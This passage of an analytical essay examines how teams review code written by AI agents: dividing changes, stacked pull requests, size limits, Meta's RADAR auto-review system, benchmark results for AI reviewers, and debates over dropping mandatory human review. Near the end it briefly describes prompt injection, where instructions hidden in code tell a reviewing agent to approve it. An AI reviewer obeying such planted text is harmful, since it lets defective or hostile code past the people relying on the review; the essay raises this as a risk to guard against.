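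This gain can't all be credited to division, because the agents also received the result of an automatic search for the commit that first broke the tests. Without that search, commits from two other dividing methods raised the success rates by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. An agent repairing a failing test also starts with evidence of a defect, whereas a reviewer has to discover that something is wrong. Jiang and colleagues say that the benefit for human reviewers has yet to be evaluated.

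One of their cases shows a risk of giving such commits to reviewers. An agent had deleted some line breaks that a program's help text needed. RucTangle isolated the deletion but described the line breaks as "redundant" in its message. One repair attempt found the right fix but kept returning to that message and ran out of steps without changing anything. Dividing a change by purpose gives each part a stated purpose, and a wrong one can make a defect look intentional. A human reviewer could easily accept the same explanation and approve the deletion.

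### Regrouping without separating

A review tool can also keep the change whole and rearrange only how it is displayed. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) groups changed functions by which ones call each other, so that a reviewer can follow a calculation from start to finish across several files. In 15 pull requests that the researchers examined by hand, 58 of the 110 called functions that a reader needed to understand were in a different file from the code that called them.

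This keeps every part of the change available to the reviewer, which matters for defects that span two purposes. But in the median pull request, calls linked only 30 percent of the changed functions to another changed function, and the rest would stand alone.

Seven developers tried the tool and mostly found it easier to get an overview with it than on GitHub. Gyawali and colleagues had told them that the aim was to understand the change, not to count problems, so the study has no result on defects. The tool shows a function again in every group that uses it, and one participant mistook this for duplication in the code. That is awkward for reviewers trying to spot the duplicated functions that agents tend to write.

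### The missing experiment

To test how dividing agent-written changes affects defect detection, researchers could take a change of 1,000 to 2,000 lines that serves several purposes and seed it with perhaps 20 defects. Some defects would be visible in one place, and others only by comparing two parts of the change, including parts with different purposes. The researchers would then randomly assign each reviewer the whole change, a version cut into pieces of equal length, or a version divided by purpose.

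Some reviewers should have the same total time whichever version they get, to show whether dividing a change makes defects easier to see. The others should take as long as they like, to show whether people spend more time on a divided change. Using 20 defects instead of three would also make each person's yield a much less erratic measure, so the experiment would need fewer people to detect a moderate effect.

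A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment. The closest is planned as future work in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Developers will review agent-written changes while researchers record the defects they find, their false alarms, their decisions and their time. Some will see only the changed lines, and others will also get the prompt, a short summary of the reasoning or the full record of the agent's session. The experiment could show which explanations help reviewers, but the plan does not include dividing the changes.

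## Dividing agent-written changes in practice

Teams already divide agents' changes without waiting for such an experiment. Some plan the division before the agent writes any code, some limit the size of each pull request, and some split the finished change into smaller ones.

### What dividing can gain

Take a change of 1,200 lines with 24 defects, or 20 per kLOC. With the same constant as before (c = 240), the simple search model gives these results:

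| How the reviewer reads the change | Total time | Reading rate | Yield | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 3 hours | 400 LOC per hour | 45% | 10.8 of 24 |
| Six units of 200 lines, half an hour each | 3 hours | 400 LOC per hour | 45% | 10.8 of 24 |
| Six units of 200 lines, an hour each | 6 hours | 200 LOC per hour | 70% | 16.8 of 24 |

Only the three extra hours raise the yield. Paulk estimates the increase at 5 to 10 percentage points, which would mean finding just one or two more defects.

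So division helps only if reviewers then spend more time per line, find the lines easier to compare, or tire less. If grouping related lines raised c by half, the yield at 400 LOC per hour would rise from 45 to 59 percent, but di Biase and colleagues saw no such gain with their short change. If tiredness halved the rate at which a reviewer notices defects in the third hour, the yield for the whole change would fall to 39 percent. Spreading the units over two days would bring it back to 45 percent, as would a long break in the middle of the undivided change.

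Division also takes time that the table leaves out, because the reviewer has to work out the context again for each unit. If this takes ten minutes each time, it uses 10 of the 180 minutes for the undivided change and 60 for the six units. To finish in the remaining time, the reviewer would have to read the undivided change at about 420 LOC per hour and the six units at 600, which lowers the yield from 43 to 33 percent. The team would have to add 50 minutes to the review of the six units to bring the yield back to 43 percent.

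### What a unit needs

A reviewer can judge a unit on its own only if the program runs with it in place, the unit includes tests for what it adds, and its description gives its purpose.

Some edits can't meet the first condition separately. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a program has a list of storage systems and a setting that names the default, and a change replaces `local` with `sqlite` in both. If either edit is applied alone, the program looks up a name that isn't in the list and fails to start, so both edits have to go into one unit.

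A program that starts can still be temporarily broken. Jiang and colleagues measured how many of the tests that pass on the finished code stopped passing at some point before the change was complete. The average was 1.7 percent with RucTangle, which divides a finished change by purpose, and 16 to 32 percent with the other four methods. A reviewer who runs the tests on one of those unfinished versions can't easily tell whether a failure is a real defect or one that the next unit will repair.

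Even official guidance can break the second condition. GitHub's tutorial *Stack AI-generated code in pull requests* includes a sample plan for adding user accounts in four layers, with all the tests in the fourth. Reviewers of the first three layers would have no tests of the new code to run or read. It would be better to put each layer's tests in that layer and leave only the tests of the whole feature until last.

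### Planning the units before writing code

The tutorial's general method is sound. The developer splits the feature into layers and puts the layers that others depend on at the bottom. The agent can propose the layers or point out any that look too large, but the developer decides on the split. The agent then builds one layer at a time, and the developer reviews each before the agent starts the next, because a mistake in a lower layer affects everything built on it.

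For free shipping in the online shop, a plan might look like this:

| Unit | Change | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New function `ships_free(total)`, with tests for orders of $49.99, $50 and $50.01 | Does the rule match the request? |
| 2 | `shipping.py` uses the function | Is the charge zero whenever the rule applies? |
| 3 | `basket_page.py` uses the function | Does the message appear under the same rule? |

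The $50 limit is now in one place, so the basket page and the charge can't use different comparison signs. But the two files could still pass different totals to the function, one before a discount and the other after it, and each call would look reasonable alone. The developer can reduce this risk by stating in the plan what the units share, in this case that `total` means the amount after discounts.

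A plan can also list many similar units that don't depend on each other. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a `/batch` command that has the agent study the code, propose 5 to 30 independent units and wait for approval. A separate agent carries out each unit in its own copy of the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request. This suits work such as translating many files into another programming language. It works badly if the units are related, because two agents may each write the same helper function, and neither pull request will show the duplicate. Thirty units of 200 lines would still take 30 hours to read at 200 lines per hour.

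There is little evidence on whether plans improve review. Dao, Pham and colleagues analysed 33,707 agent-written pull requests in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026). Pull requests with a plan in the description were abandoned less often after human feedback. However, the study detected plans by searching for words such as "steps:", so some may have been written after the code. The difference could also arise because developers who ask for plans are more likely to answer feedback.

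### Setting a size limit

An agent doesn't reliably keep to a size limit in its instructions. Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues (2026), in *Pomona*, describe a tool of the same name at Bloomberg, the financial data company where most of them work. The tool keeps a list of small improvements to a program and opens a pull request for the most useful one. The team told it to change about 10 lines each time and put any further work back on the list. Over three months, it opened 39 pull requests with a median of 37 changed lines, and the largest had 168. The team then raised the limit to 100 lines and added an automatic check that rejects anything larger.

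The team merged 32 of the 39 pull requests, 25 of them with no comment or other interaction beyond the required review. Half of all the pull requests closed within 2 hours and 14 minutes. These are the most detailed figures from any company in this section, but they include no earlier period for comparison and no count of missed defects. Two-thirds of the pull requests fixed violations of a code checker's rules, so the results show that people quickly approve small, mechanical edits, but not whether the same limit would work for new features.

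Most of the surveyed Microsoft reviewers who had worked with a size limit rated it highly, but an agent could stay under a 100-line limit by leaving out the tests or stopping halfway through a task. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging agents' pull requests with more than 500 added lines. They acknowledge that a size limit penalises necessary large restructurings, and propose exceptions for pull requests linked to a recorded issue.

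### Stacked pull requests

Stacking lets an agent continue with the next unit while earlier ones wait for review. GitHub began offering built-in support in July 2026. According to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026), a team can merge the lower part of a stack, and GitHub automatically moves the rest onto the updated main branch. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests* explains that every pull request in a stack must meet the main branch's rules, so changes in the middle of a stack can't bypass required checks.

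GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* describes a product search that would have arrived as one pull request of 1,721 lines. Agents instead build it in four layers: the product data, the search service, the chat assistant's use of that service, and the display. Each layer has its own pull request, with a map of the stack at the top and, below it, only what that layer adds to the one beneath. GitHub recommends reading the stack from top to bottom to learn the goal, then reviewing it from bottom to top.

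GitHub suggests that reviewers of the second layer ask whether it handles errors itself or leaves them to a later layer. To judge whether that choice works, they have to look at the later layer too. The layers are also still large. Four equal layers would have 430 lines each, more than SmartBear's maximum, and keeping each to 200 lines would take nine layers. West, quoted in InfoQ (2026), puts the practical limit at three or four pull requests, because beyond that the effort of tracking dependencies starts to outweigh the benefits.

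Rework is the other main drawback. In GitHub's example, the automatic reviewer finds two problems in the bottom layer. After the agent fixes them, GitHub blocks the merge until someone rebases the three upper layers, which means reapplying their changes to the corrected version. A single command does this, and the tests run again. But a person still has to decide whether an earlier approval of the third layer is still valid now that the code beneath it has changed.

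Open-source projects that use the review tool Gerrit have worked with stacks for years. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) covers 29,580 stacks in 15 repositories. Stacked changes took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as single changes of similar size and went through 1.5 times as many revisions. Developers also altered the dependencies of a third of them during review.

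These figures overstate how much time stacking adds to ordinary changes. The difference was small in most size groups and large only for changes of 1,000 lines or more. In ONAP, one of the three groups of projects, changes of 30 to 99 lines took a median of 25 hours whether or not they were in a stack. Developers probably also use stacks for harder work, and a stacked change has to wait for the one below it however quickly reviewers read it. The study doesn't measure defects, so the extra time could include more careful review.

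### Separating mechanical edits from new behaviour

In the search model, dividing a change helps most when it shows the reviewer which lines need little time. Suppose that 900 of the 1,200 lines rename a variable and the other 300 contain the new logic and all the defects. A reviewer who reads everything at 400 LOC per hour takes three hours and finds 45 percent of the defects. If the renaming is in its own unit, the reviewer can check it in half an hour and spend the other two and a half hours on the logic. The reviewer then reads the logic at 120 LOC per hour, and the yield rises to 86 percent in the same total time.

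The danger is that a behaviour change ends up in the mechanical unit. If an agent renames `total` throughout the shop's code and also changes one `>=` to `>`, a reviewer reading the renaming at 1,800 LOC per hour has a 12 percent chance of noticing the changed operator. The reviewer can find it more reliably by using a tool to apply the same renaming to the old code and comparing the result with the agent's version, which leaves only the unexpected edit.

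Mechanical edits that a tool can verify don't need small units. Belhouchette and colleagues report that in December 2018, a developer on Horizon, part of the OpenStack cloud software, divided a clean-up into 17 stacks averaging nine changes each, or about 150 reviews. When a tool has made all the edits, the reviewer can verify them as one large unit by running the tool again, which takes much less effort.

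### Dividing a finished change

An agent can also split a finished change into an ordered series of smaller ones for the reviewer, as RucTangle does. apenwarr.ca's *You'll like it* recommends using agents to explore a large change freely, then breaking a successful one into patches of 500 lines and reviewing them one by one. According to the post, however, some changes aren't suited to small steps.

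Splitting a change late can go badly wrong when several people are working on the same code. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a case at Google's Office of the CTO. A pull request that included a rewritten dashboard had become too large for any reviewer to grasp, so the team tried to split it. The first part could not merge without the second, the second needed the third, and the third was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. The team had already approved the simple fourth part, and other developers kept editing the same files. By the end of the week, the main version was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole.

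A tool that merges strictly from the bottom up might have kept the main version working, but the team would still have had to wait for the third part. Boonstra's team now lets reviewers approve a change on condition that its tests pass, which saves a 12-hour wait between time zones. Boonstra also warns that people who constantly have to approve tiny changes begin to click "Approve" by reflex, so very small changes could reduce the time spent per line. The account appeared on the blog of Google Cloud, which sells AI coding tools, and it contains no measurements of the team's reviews before or after it changed its process.

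### Defects that fall between units

Any division can separate two lines that a reviewer needs to compare. Suppose that 6 of the 24 defects in the 1,200-line change span several parts, about the same share as in Baum and colleagues' larger changes, and that nobody can find them because each has its two parts in different units. The results in the earlier table then become:

| How the reviewer reads the change | Defects found, if 6 fall between units |
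|---|---|
| All at once, in 3 hours | 10.8 of 24 |
| Six units, half an hour each | 8.1 of 24 |
| Six units, an hour each | 12.6 of 24 |

Doubling the reading time now finds fewer than two additional defects. This result rests on a harsh assumption, since Baum and colleagues' reviewers missed most defects of this kind even when they could see the whole change. A reviewer who reads all the units in order may also remember enough of the first to notice a conflict in the third.

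That is a reason for having one person review the whole stack. GitHub presents dividing the review as an advantage, because a data specialist can review one layer and an interface specialist another without either reading the entire feature. Each may know their own layer better, but then nobody is responsible for checking that the layers fit together. If a team assigns the layers to different people, someone should also read the places where one layer uses another.

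### Rootly's case against small pull requests

Rootly, which sells incident-management software, required small pull requests for two years and then dropped the rule. Rootly's *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* explains that agents now write over 80 percent of its pull requests and tend to produce a complete feature at once. When developers asked agents to split a feature into a stack of pull requests, the results were technically correct but harder to follow. Comments on the second pull request often depended on decisions in the fourth, and reviewers had to understand the full feature to judge any part of it.

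Rootly now labels each change by how much damage a failure could do. It merges significant new features behind a feature flag, a switch that keeps the code turned off, then turns them on for its own team, a few customers, 10 percent of customers and finally everyone. By this standard, a 3,000-line feature behind a flag can be low risk, while 12 lines that alter a database index on a table with 50 million rows are high risk.

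Rootly is right that size is a poor guide to the possible damage. But review size and the reach of a failure affect different parts of the same product:

expected harm = defects present × (1 − yield) × average harm per missed defect

At 20 defects per kLOC, the 3,000-line feature contains 60 defects, and a reviewer reading at 1,000 LOC per hour would miss about 47 of them. The 12-line change contains 0.24 defects on average. Even if nobody reviewed the short change, a defect in it would have to do about 200 times as much harm as one in the feature for the two changes to have equal expected harm. That is plausible if the index could stop the whole service and the feature is still turned off for customers.

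A flag protects customers only from code that it controls. Rootly itself mentions a flag that covers the normal path through the code but not the error path, and a database change that deletes a column another program still uses. Such exceptions are easier to miss in a 3,000-line change. A gradual release also helps only if someone notices the failures. If a few customers with orders of exactly $50 were wrongly charged for shipping, the shop could easily turn the feature on for everyone without finding out.

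Rootly's experience with stacks is useful, but it doesn't show that dropping stacks improved anything, because the post gives no figures on defects, incidents or review time. Rootly also has an interest in persuading companies to invest in handling failures after release. Others share its view, however. According to InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics*, the backup company Rewind has adopted the same kind of risk label. Patrick Debois, a prominent figure in software operations, goes further and argues that a team with shared goals may not need pull requests at all when agents work fast.

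### Will teams keep agents' changes small?

*We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, which compares two projects at Lunar Logic, predicts that teams won't keep changes small, although they could simply tell the agent to do so. Stopping the agent every 200 lines adds back-and-forth and visibly slows the work, while the harm from missed defects comes later. Willison, in *Anti-patterns*, recommends several small pull requests over one big one and notes that a coding agent makes it easy to split the work.

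Willison answers part of the objection, because a tool like RucTangle starts after the agent has finished, so the agent doesn't have to slow down. But six units that each take an hour to read still take six hours. If a team wants the agent's work merged by the afternoon, making the work easy to divide will lead reviewers to give six quick approvals instead of one.

The experience at Bloomberg suggests that teams can limit how many pull requests an agent opens. One team member started Pomona by hand each time so that the team could control the number. The team aimed for one a day and got 39 in 55 working days. These pull requests were optional improvements, though, and a team under pressure to deliver a feature would find it harder to wait.

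### Limiting open pull requests

Limiting incoming pull requests directly protects reviewers' reading time. Since February 2026, GitHub has let repository owners accept pull requests only from approved collaborators or turn them off altogether (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Since June, owners have also been able to cap how many pull requests each outside contributor has open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). A contributor who reaches the cap has to close or merge one before opening another.

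Pull requests opened by an agent count towards its user's limit. Drafts don't count, and owners can exempt people they trust. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes a maintainer of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, who says the limit has made the team want to review pull requests again. The post doesn't report how the limits affected waiting times or defects.

Some projects are stricter. Pi automatically closes pull requests from untrusted contributors, according to *The Final Bottleneck*, a blog post that argues for slowing new code whenever it outpaces review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that the Rust programming language project accepts AI-generated changes only for noncritical code, and only if contributors disclose them and arrange them in advance.

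A cap on the number of open pull requests can encourage larger ones. A contributor limited to two has a reason to combine six separate changes into one, so the cap needs to be paired with a size limit. GitHub's cap also doesn't apply to accounts with write access, which usually include those of a company's own developers and the agents they run.

Such a team can set its limit from the time it has for reading. Two reviewers who each read for two hours a day at 200 LOC per hour can cover 800 lines, or four units of 200 lines. If agents open more than four units a day, the queue grows unless someone reads faster or adds hours.

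## Choosing which changes a person reads

The total number of lines stays the same however a team divides its changes. The team can instead have people read fewer lines and let the rest merge after automatic checks.

### What skipping some changes can gain

Suppose reviewers have 25 hours for 10,000 changed lines that contain 200 defects. They can read everything at 400 LOC per hour, or skip half of the lines and read the others at 200. The simple search model, with the same constant as before, gives these results:

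| What people read | Defects in those lines | Yield in those lines | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 45% | 90 |
| A random half | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| A half that contains 90% of the defects | 180 | 70% | 126 |

Skipping a random half of the changes means finding fewer defects, because reading the other half more slowly doesn't make up for the defects in the skipped half. To find as many as they would by reading everything, reviewers must skip a half that contains at most about 35 percent of the defects. If slower reading raises the yield by only 5 to 10 percentage points, as Paulk's results suggest, the limit is 10 to 18 percent.

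A team therefore needs a reliable way to tell which changes are safe to skip. It can tolerate more mistakes if the defects in the skipped changes would do little harm, or if an AI reviewer finds some of them.

### How Meta's RADAR works

The largest published system of this kind is Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues describe. Each diff, or change, goes through these steps:

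1. RADAR identifies the source of the diff. Some diffs come from a codemod, a program that makes the same kind of edit in many places. If a codemod follows fixed rules, people approve it once, and its diffs then skip the risk score and the AI review. Diffs written by people or by a language model get both.
2. Eligibility rules exclude open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting law, and anything that requires extra reviews. Many of the AI-written diffs come from RACER, a tool that works from prepared prompts. Each prompt must have gone 60 days without causing a production incident, with few reverts or rejections, and has a daily limit on its diffs.
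3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Trusted RACER prompts qualify if the diff is among the safest 50 percent, and other AI sources if it is among the safest 20 percent. For diffs written by people, the usual limit is the safest 5 percent.
4. A language model reads the code and looks for safe edits, such as removing unused code, and for risks, such as logic errors or security flaws. It accepts the diff only if every edit is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
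5. Automatic builds and tests check the diff. For diffs written by people, RADAR looks at these results before it runs the AI review.
6. Automated diffs that pass everything land (merge) after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. An engineer whose own diff passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it later. If the diff also meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review at all.

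Any diff that fails a step goes to a human reviewer. In the online shop, a diff that deletes an unused function would probably pass. The free-shipping change would probably go to a person, because the AI review also checks for business logic that needs human judgement.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, and at its peak it reviewed 25,000 a day. Its diffs had one third of the revert rate and one fiftieth of the production incident rate of other diffs.

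### What the low incident rate means

These ratios don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because RADAR picks the diffs that are least likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10 percent of diffs and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. With those figures, a flagged diff is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one:

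(60/10) / (40/90) = 13.5

That gap would exist even if both groups went through the same review. RADAR is usually much more selective than this and also applies the eligibility rules, so its incident rate could be a small fraction of the rate for other diffs even if its AI review found nothing.

The rates also count all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including the 38 percent it did not land. A diff that never merges can't cause an incident. If all the reverts and incidents came from diffs RADAR landed, its rates per landed diff would be about one half of the comparison group's for reverts and one thirty-first for incidents, assuming that group includes only landed diffs.

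Experts examined the incidents from RADAR's diffs and, according to an awkwardly worded footnote, apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. This judgement was made in hindsight about an unstated number of incidents, but it suggests that skipping human review did little damage in this group. Meta could test this properly by sending a random half of the eligible diffs to human reviewers and comparing the outcomes.

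Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25 percent of diffs to the safest 50 percent, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not decline. But they report revert and incident rates only for the whole set of diffs, so the total could hide a rise among the newly eligible ones.

The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because no time can fall by more than 100 percent. Brian Houck of DX takes the figure to mean 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70 percent. If it instead means that human-reviewed diffs took 330 percent longer, the reduction is 77 percent. Either way, easy diffs would probably have closed faster than others under human review too.

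Many open-source projects already make a similar selection informally. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69 percent of agents' pull requests for tests went unreviewed, compared with 41 percent for restructured code and 25 percent for bug fixes. For human pull requests, the share was between 8 and 14 percent for every type. Leaving tests unreviewed is less safe if reviewers rely on those tests to approve other code. By contrast, Meta excludes RACER prompts with "test" in their name so that changes to the testing system get human oversight.

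### AI reviewers as first readers

Most teams that use an AI reviewer have it comment first and leave approval to a person. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* covers 278,790 conversations, in which over 95 percent of the agents' comments concerned defects or code improvements. Code authors adopted 16.6 percent of the agents' suggestions and 56.5 percent of those from people. Of the conversations that an agent started, 85 to 87 percent ended after its first comment.

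The low adoption rate may mean that many of the suggestions were wrong or trivial. But a program is also easier to ignore than a colleague, and agents made more suggestions. Neither rate measures the share of defects that the reviewers found.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same research group, followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects as AI reviewers came into use. Decisions became faster in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually and in those that moved quickly to agents. In the second group, the time to a decision fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days per thousand lines of code. Decision time did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier, simpler AI reviewers.

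Time per thousand lines of code can fall simply because changes get larger, as can the density of defects found in SmartBear's data. The pull requests with agent reviewers tended to be larger, so their size may explain some of the apparent gain in speed.

Zhong and colleagues found no matching gain in quality. They counted "review smells", signs of a poor process such as a missing description or a wait of more than two days, and did not count defects. The smell that increased most was having the same reviewer on at least half of an author's pull requests. A tool that comments on everything produces this smell automatically, so the result doesn't show that reviews got worse at finding defects.

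Their account of what people did after the agent commented is more worrying. In the fastest kinds of review, the agent usually posted a summary of the change and a person answered with one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the change was merged. If people read the summary instead of the code, they are approving code that only the agent has reviewed.

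AI review can also increase the work that reaches people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 project maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who didn't. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10 percent more pull requests, with 14 percent more review comments on each. Pull requests from people rose sharply in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept increasing.

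Maintainers chose when to adopt Copilot, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work. The bots in this study mostly followed fixed rules, so the growth in their pull requests is weak evidence about coding agents. But the higher workload fits Newman and colleagues' survey, in which reviewers who used AI found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't.

### Do AI reviewers miss more in large changes?

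The best measurements come from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). "Lights-off" means that AI both writes and reviews the code. The researchers built a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with one known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the rest only later. The AI reviewer could search the whole project but wasn't told that there was a bug.

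The best model, Claude Opus 5, listed the known bug among its five most important findings in 71.9 percent of cases. It found 79.6 percent of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. A model from five months earlier found 47.7 percent overall, so these results may soon be out of date.

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50 percent of the bugs, but they took half of the benchmark's bugs from successful human reviews, so this figure doesn't measure human yield. The AI figures aren't full yields either, because the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has ever noticed.

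Models were clearly less likely to find bugs in larger changes. Each increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of changed lines multiplied the odds of finding the bug by 0.591. A model that finds 72 percent of the bugs in changes of average size would therefore find 60 percent in changes one standard deviation larger and 47 percent in changes two standard deviations larger. Bugs were also harder to find in changes that mixed several kinds of files, such as code, tests and settings. These estimates account for the type of change and the severity of the bug, but large changes may still contain bugs that are harder to find for other reasons.

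AI reviewers probably miss bugs in large changes for somewhat different reasons than people do. The six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6 percent of cases and commented on it in 80.2 percent, but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. When they missed a bug, they had usually read the right code without recognizing what was wrong with it, rather than skipping the file as tired people do.

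In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated its intended behavior. An AI reviewer may make the same mistake with the shop's free-shipping change if it relies on the description "Orders of $50 or more ship free" and accepts `total > 50`, which excludes orders of exactly $50.

The models also did worse on code from two large private projects, by up to 25.5 percentage points. Bugs there were less often visible in the changed lines alone (23 percent, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects), but this explained only about a fifth of the performance gap. Companies that use the open-source results to decide which of their own changes a person can skip will probably overestimate how well the models work on their code.

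*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) reports much lower figures. Eight models found only 15 to 31 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests, and all of them did worse when given more of the surrounding code. These models were older, and the test counted everything people had commented on, not just confirmed bugs. It also gave each model a fixed package of text, whereas the agents in the newer benchmark could look up what they needed. Even so, the result suggests that giving an AI reviewer more to read can make it less accurate.

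Companies that sell AI reviewers publish less useful numbers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives results for the company's small and large pull requests. The last column is calculated from the size limits.

| Lines changed | Pull requests with findings | Average number of findings | Findings per kLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 31% | 0.5 | More than 10 |
| Over 1,000 | 84% | 7.5 | Less than 7.5 |

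The tool finds more problems in large pull requests but fewer per line, even though it assigns more agents to them. SmartBear saw the same pattern in human reviewers, and it is just as ambiguous here. Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, but engineers may ignore wrong findings without marking them.

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot comments in 71 percent of its reviews, with an average of about 5.1 comments per review. GitHub says that having the tool plan its review first helps considerably with long pull requests, but doesn't give results by size. Xu and colleagues give results by size, but only for speed. A pull request of average size merged at a rate about 16 percent higher when Copilot had reviewed it, and they estimate that this advantage would shrink to 8 percent for a pull request ten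 times as large.

The specific limits of 200 and 400 lines for human reviewers don't apply to AI reviewers, because they are based on how fast people read and how long they can concentrate. Nobody has found a change size at which AI reviewers suddenly get worse. A team can also pay for more effort on a large change. In the benchmark, one small model's detection rate rose from 36 to 57 percent of the bugs at its highest effort setting, which cost 23 times as much.

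The advice to keep changes small and avoid mixing purposes probably applies to AI-generated code. Yang and colleagues recommend separating unrelated changes, but they compared different pull requests and didn't test the same change both whole and divided. That test would be easy to run with AI reviewers, because the same model can review both versions without the first review affecting the second.

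### Should a person have to approve every change?

Monperrus would end mandatory human review for most changes. An independent agent would check what another agent wrote, and people would read a summary of the result. They would step in only when the agents are uncertain or the stakes are high, as with new architecture or regulated code. Monperrus argues that agents now catch so many defects that the few extra ones people find no longer justify mandatory human review.

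For that to be true, people must find very little that AI reviewers miss. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9 percent of the bugs, and adding those that human reviewers caught raises the total to 82.1 percent. People therefore caught about 36 percent of what the model missed (10.2 of 28.1 points), which is far from zero. This estimate is rough because it depends on the benchmark's even split between bugs caught before and after the merge.

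However, the bugs in the benchmark aren't limited to routine changes, and the people who caught them may have read more carefully than today's overloaded reviewers. People may also add less when they read the AI's comments first. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert reviewers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems, but didn't find more of the serious ones and saved no time.

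Monperrus's approach also depends on the reviewing agent catching mistakes that the writing agent misses. Two copies of the same model may misread a request in the same way. Monperrus therefore suggests using different models, and lists the agents' independence and a fair comparison with human reviewers as topics for future research. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, the same agent had both roles in 94 percent of the 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code. Another risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the code that tell the reviewing agent to approve it.

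Houck objects that review has always had purposes besides finding defects. It is also how a team learns what its software does and why, and how junior developers see how experienced ones think. Houck admires RADAR because it saves people's attention for the changes that need judgement, but warns that many sensible decisions to skip a review could eventually leave nobody who understands the system. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but judge it still favourable at Meta.

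Houck's argument would hold even if reviewers found few defects, but it requires them to read the code, because nobody learns anything from a silent approval given after ten seconds. The time people save by skipping some changes therefore has to go into reading the others, and none of the studies of AI reviewers measured whether it does.

In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) wants the same benefits as Houck but thinks review is a poor way to get them. Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, would have people design and write code together, so that they discuss alternatives before anyone builds one. Automatic tests would enforce the agreed rules, and people would review only exceptions, such as changes to security or to an unfamiliar part of a critical system. Laycock also rejects replacing human reviewers with AI agents, because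 doing so preserves a process that may no longer make sense.

This approach is meant to reduce the number of defects, so that the yield of review matters less. If the shop's team discusses free shipping beforehand, someone may ask what happens at exactly $50, and a test for that amount would catch the wrong comparison sign. However, Laycock gives no data on how many defects such practices prevent, and the team still has to recognise the exceptions. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said they would not have noticed the problem.

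All three would let some changes merge without a person reading them, so a team using any of them needs to know how many serious defects those changes contain. It can estimate this by having people carefully read a random sample of the changes that would otherwise skip review. If they read 300 and find no serious defect, then probably fewer than 1 percent of the skipped changes (3/300, at 95 percent confidence) have a serious defect that careful reading would reveal. At 200 LOC per hour and 60 lines per change, reading the sample takes 90 hours. The estimate leaves out defects that careful readers miss, but mandatory review wouldn't have caught those either.
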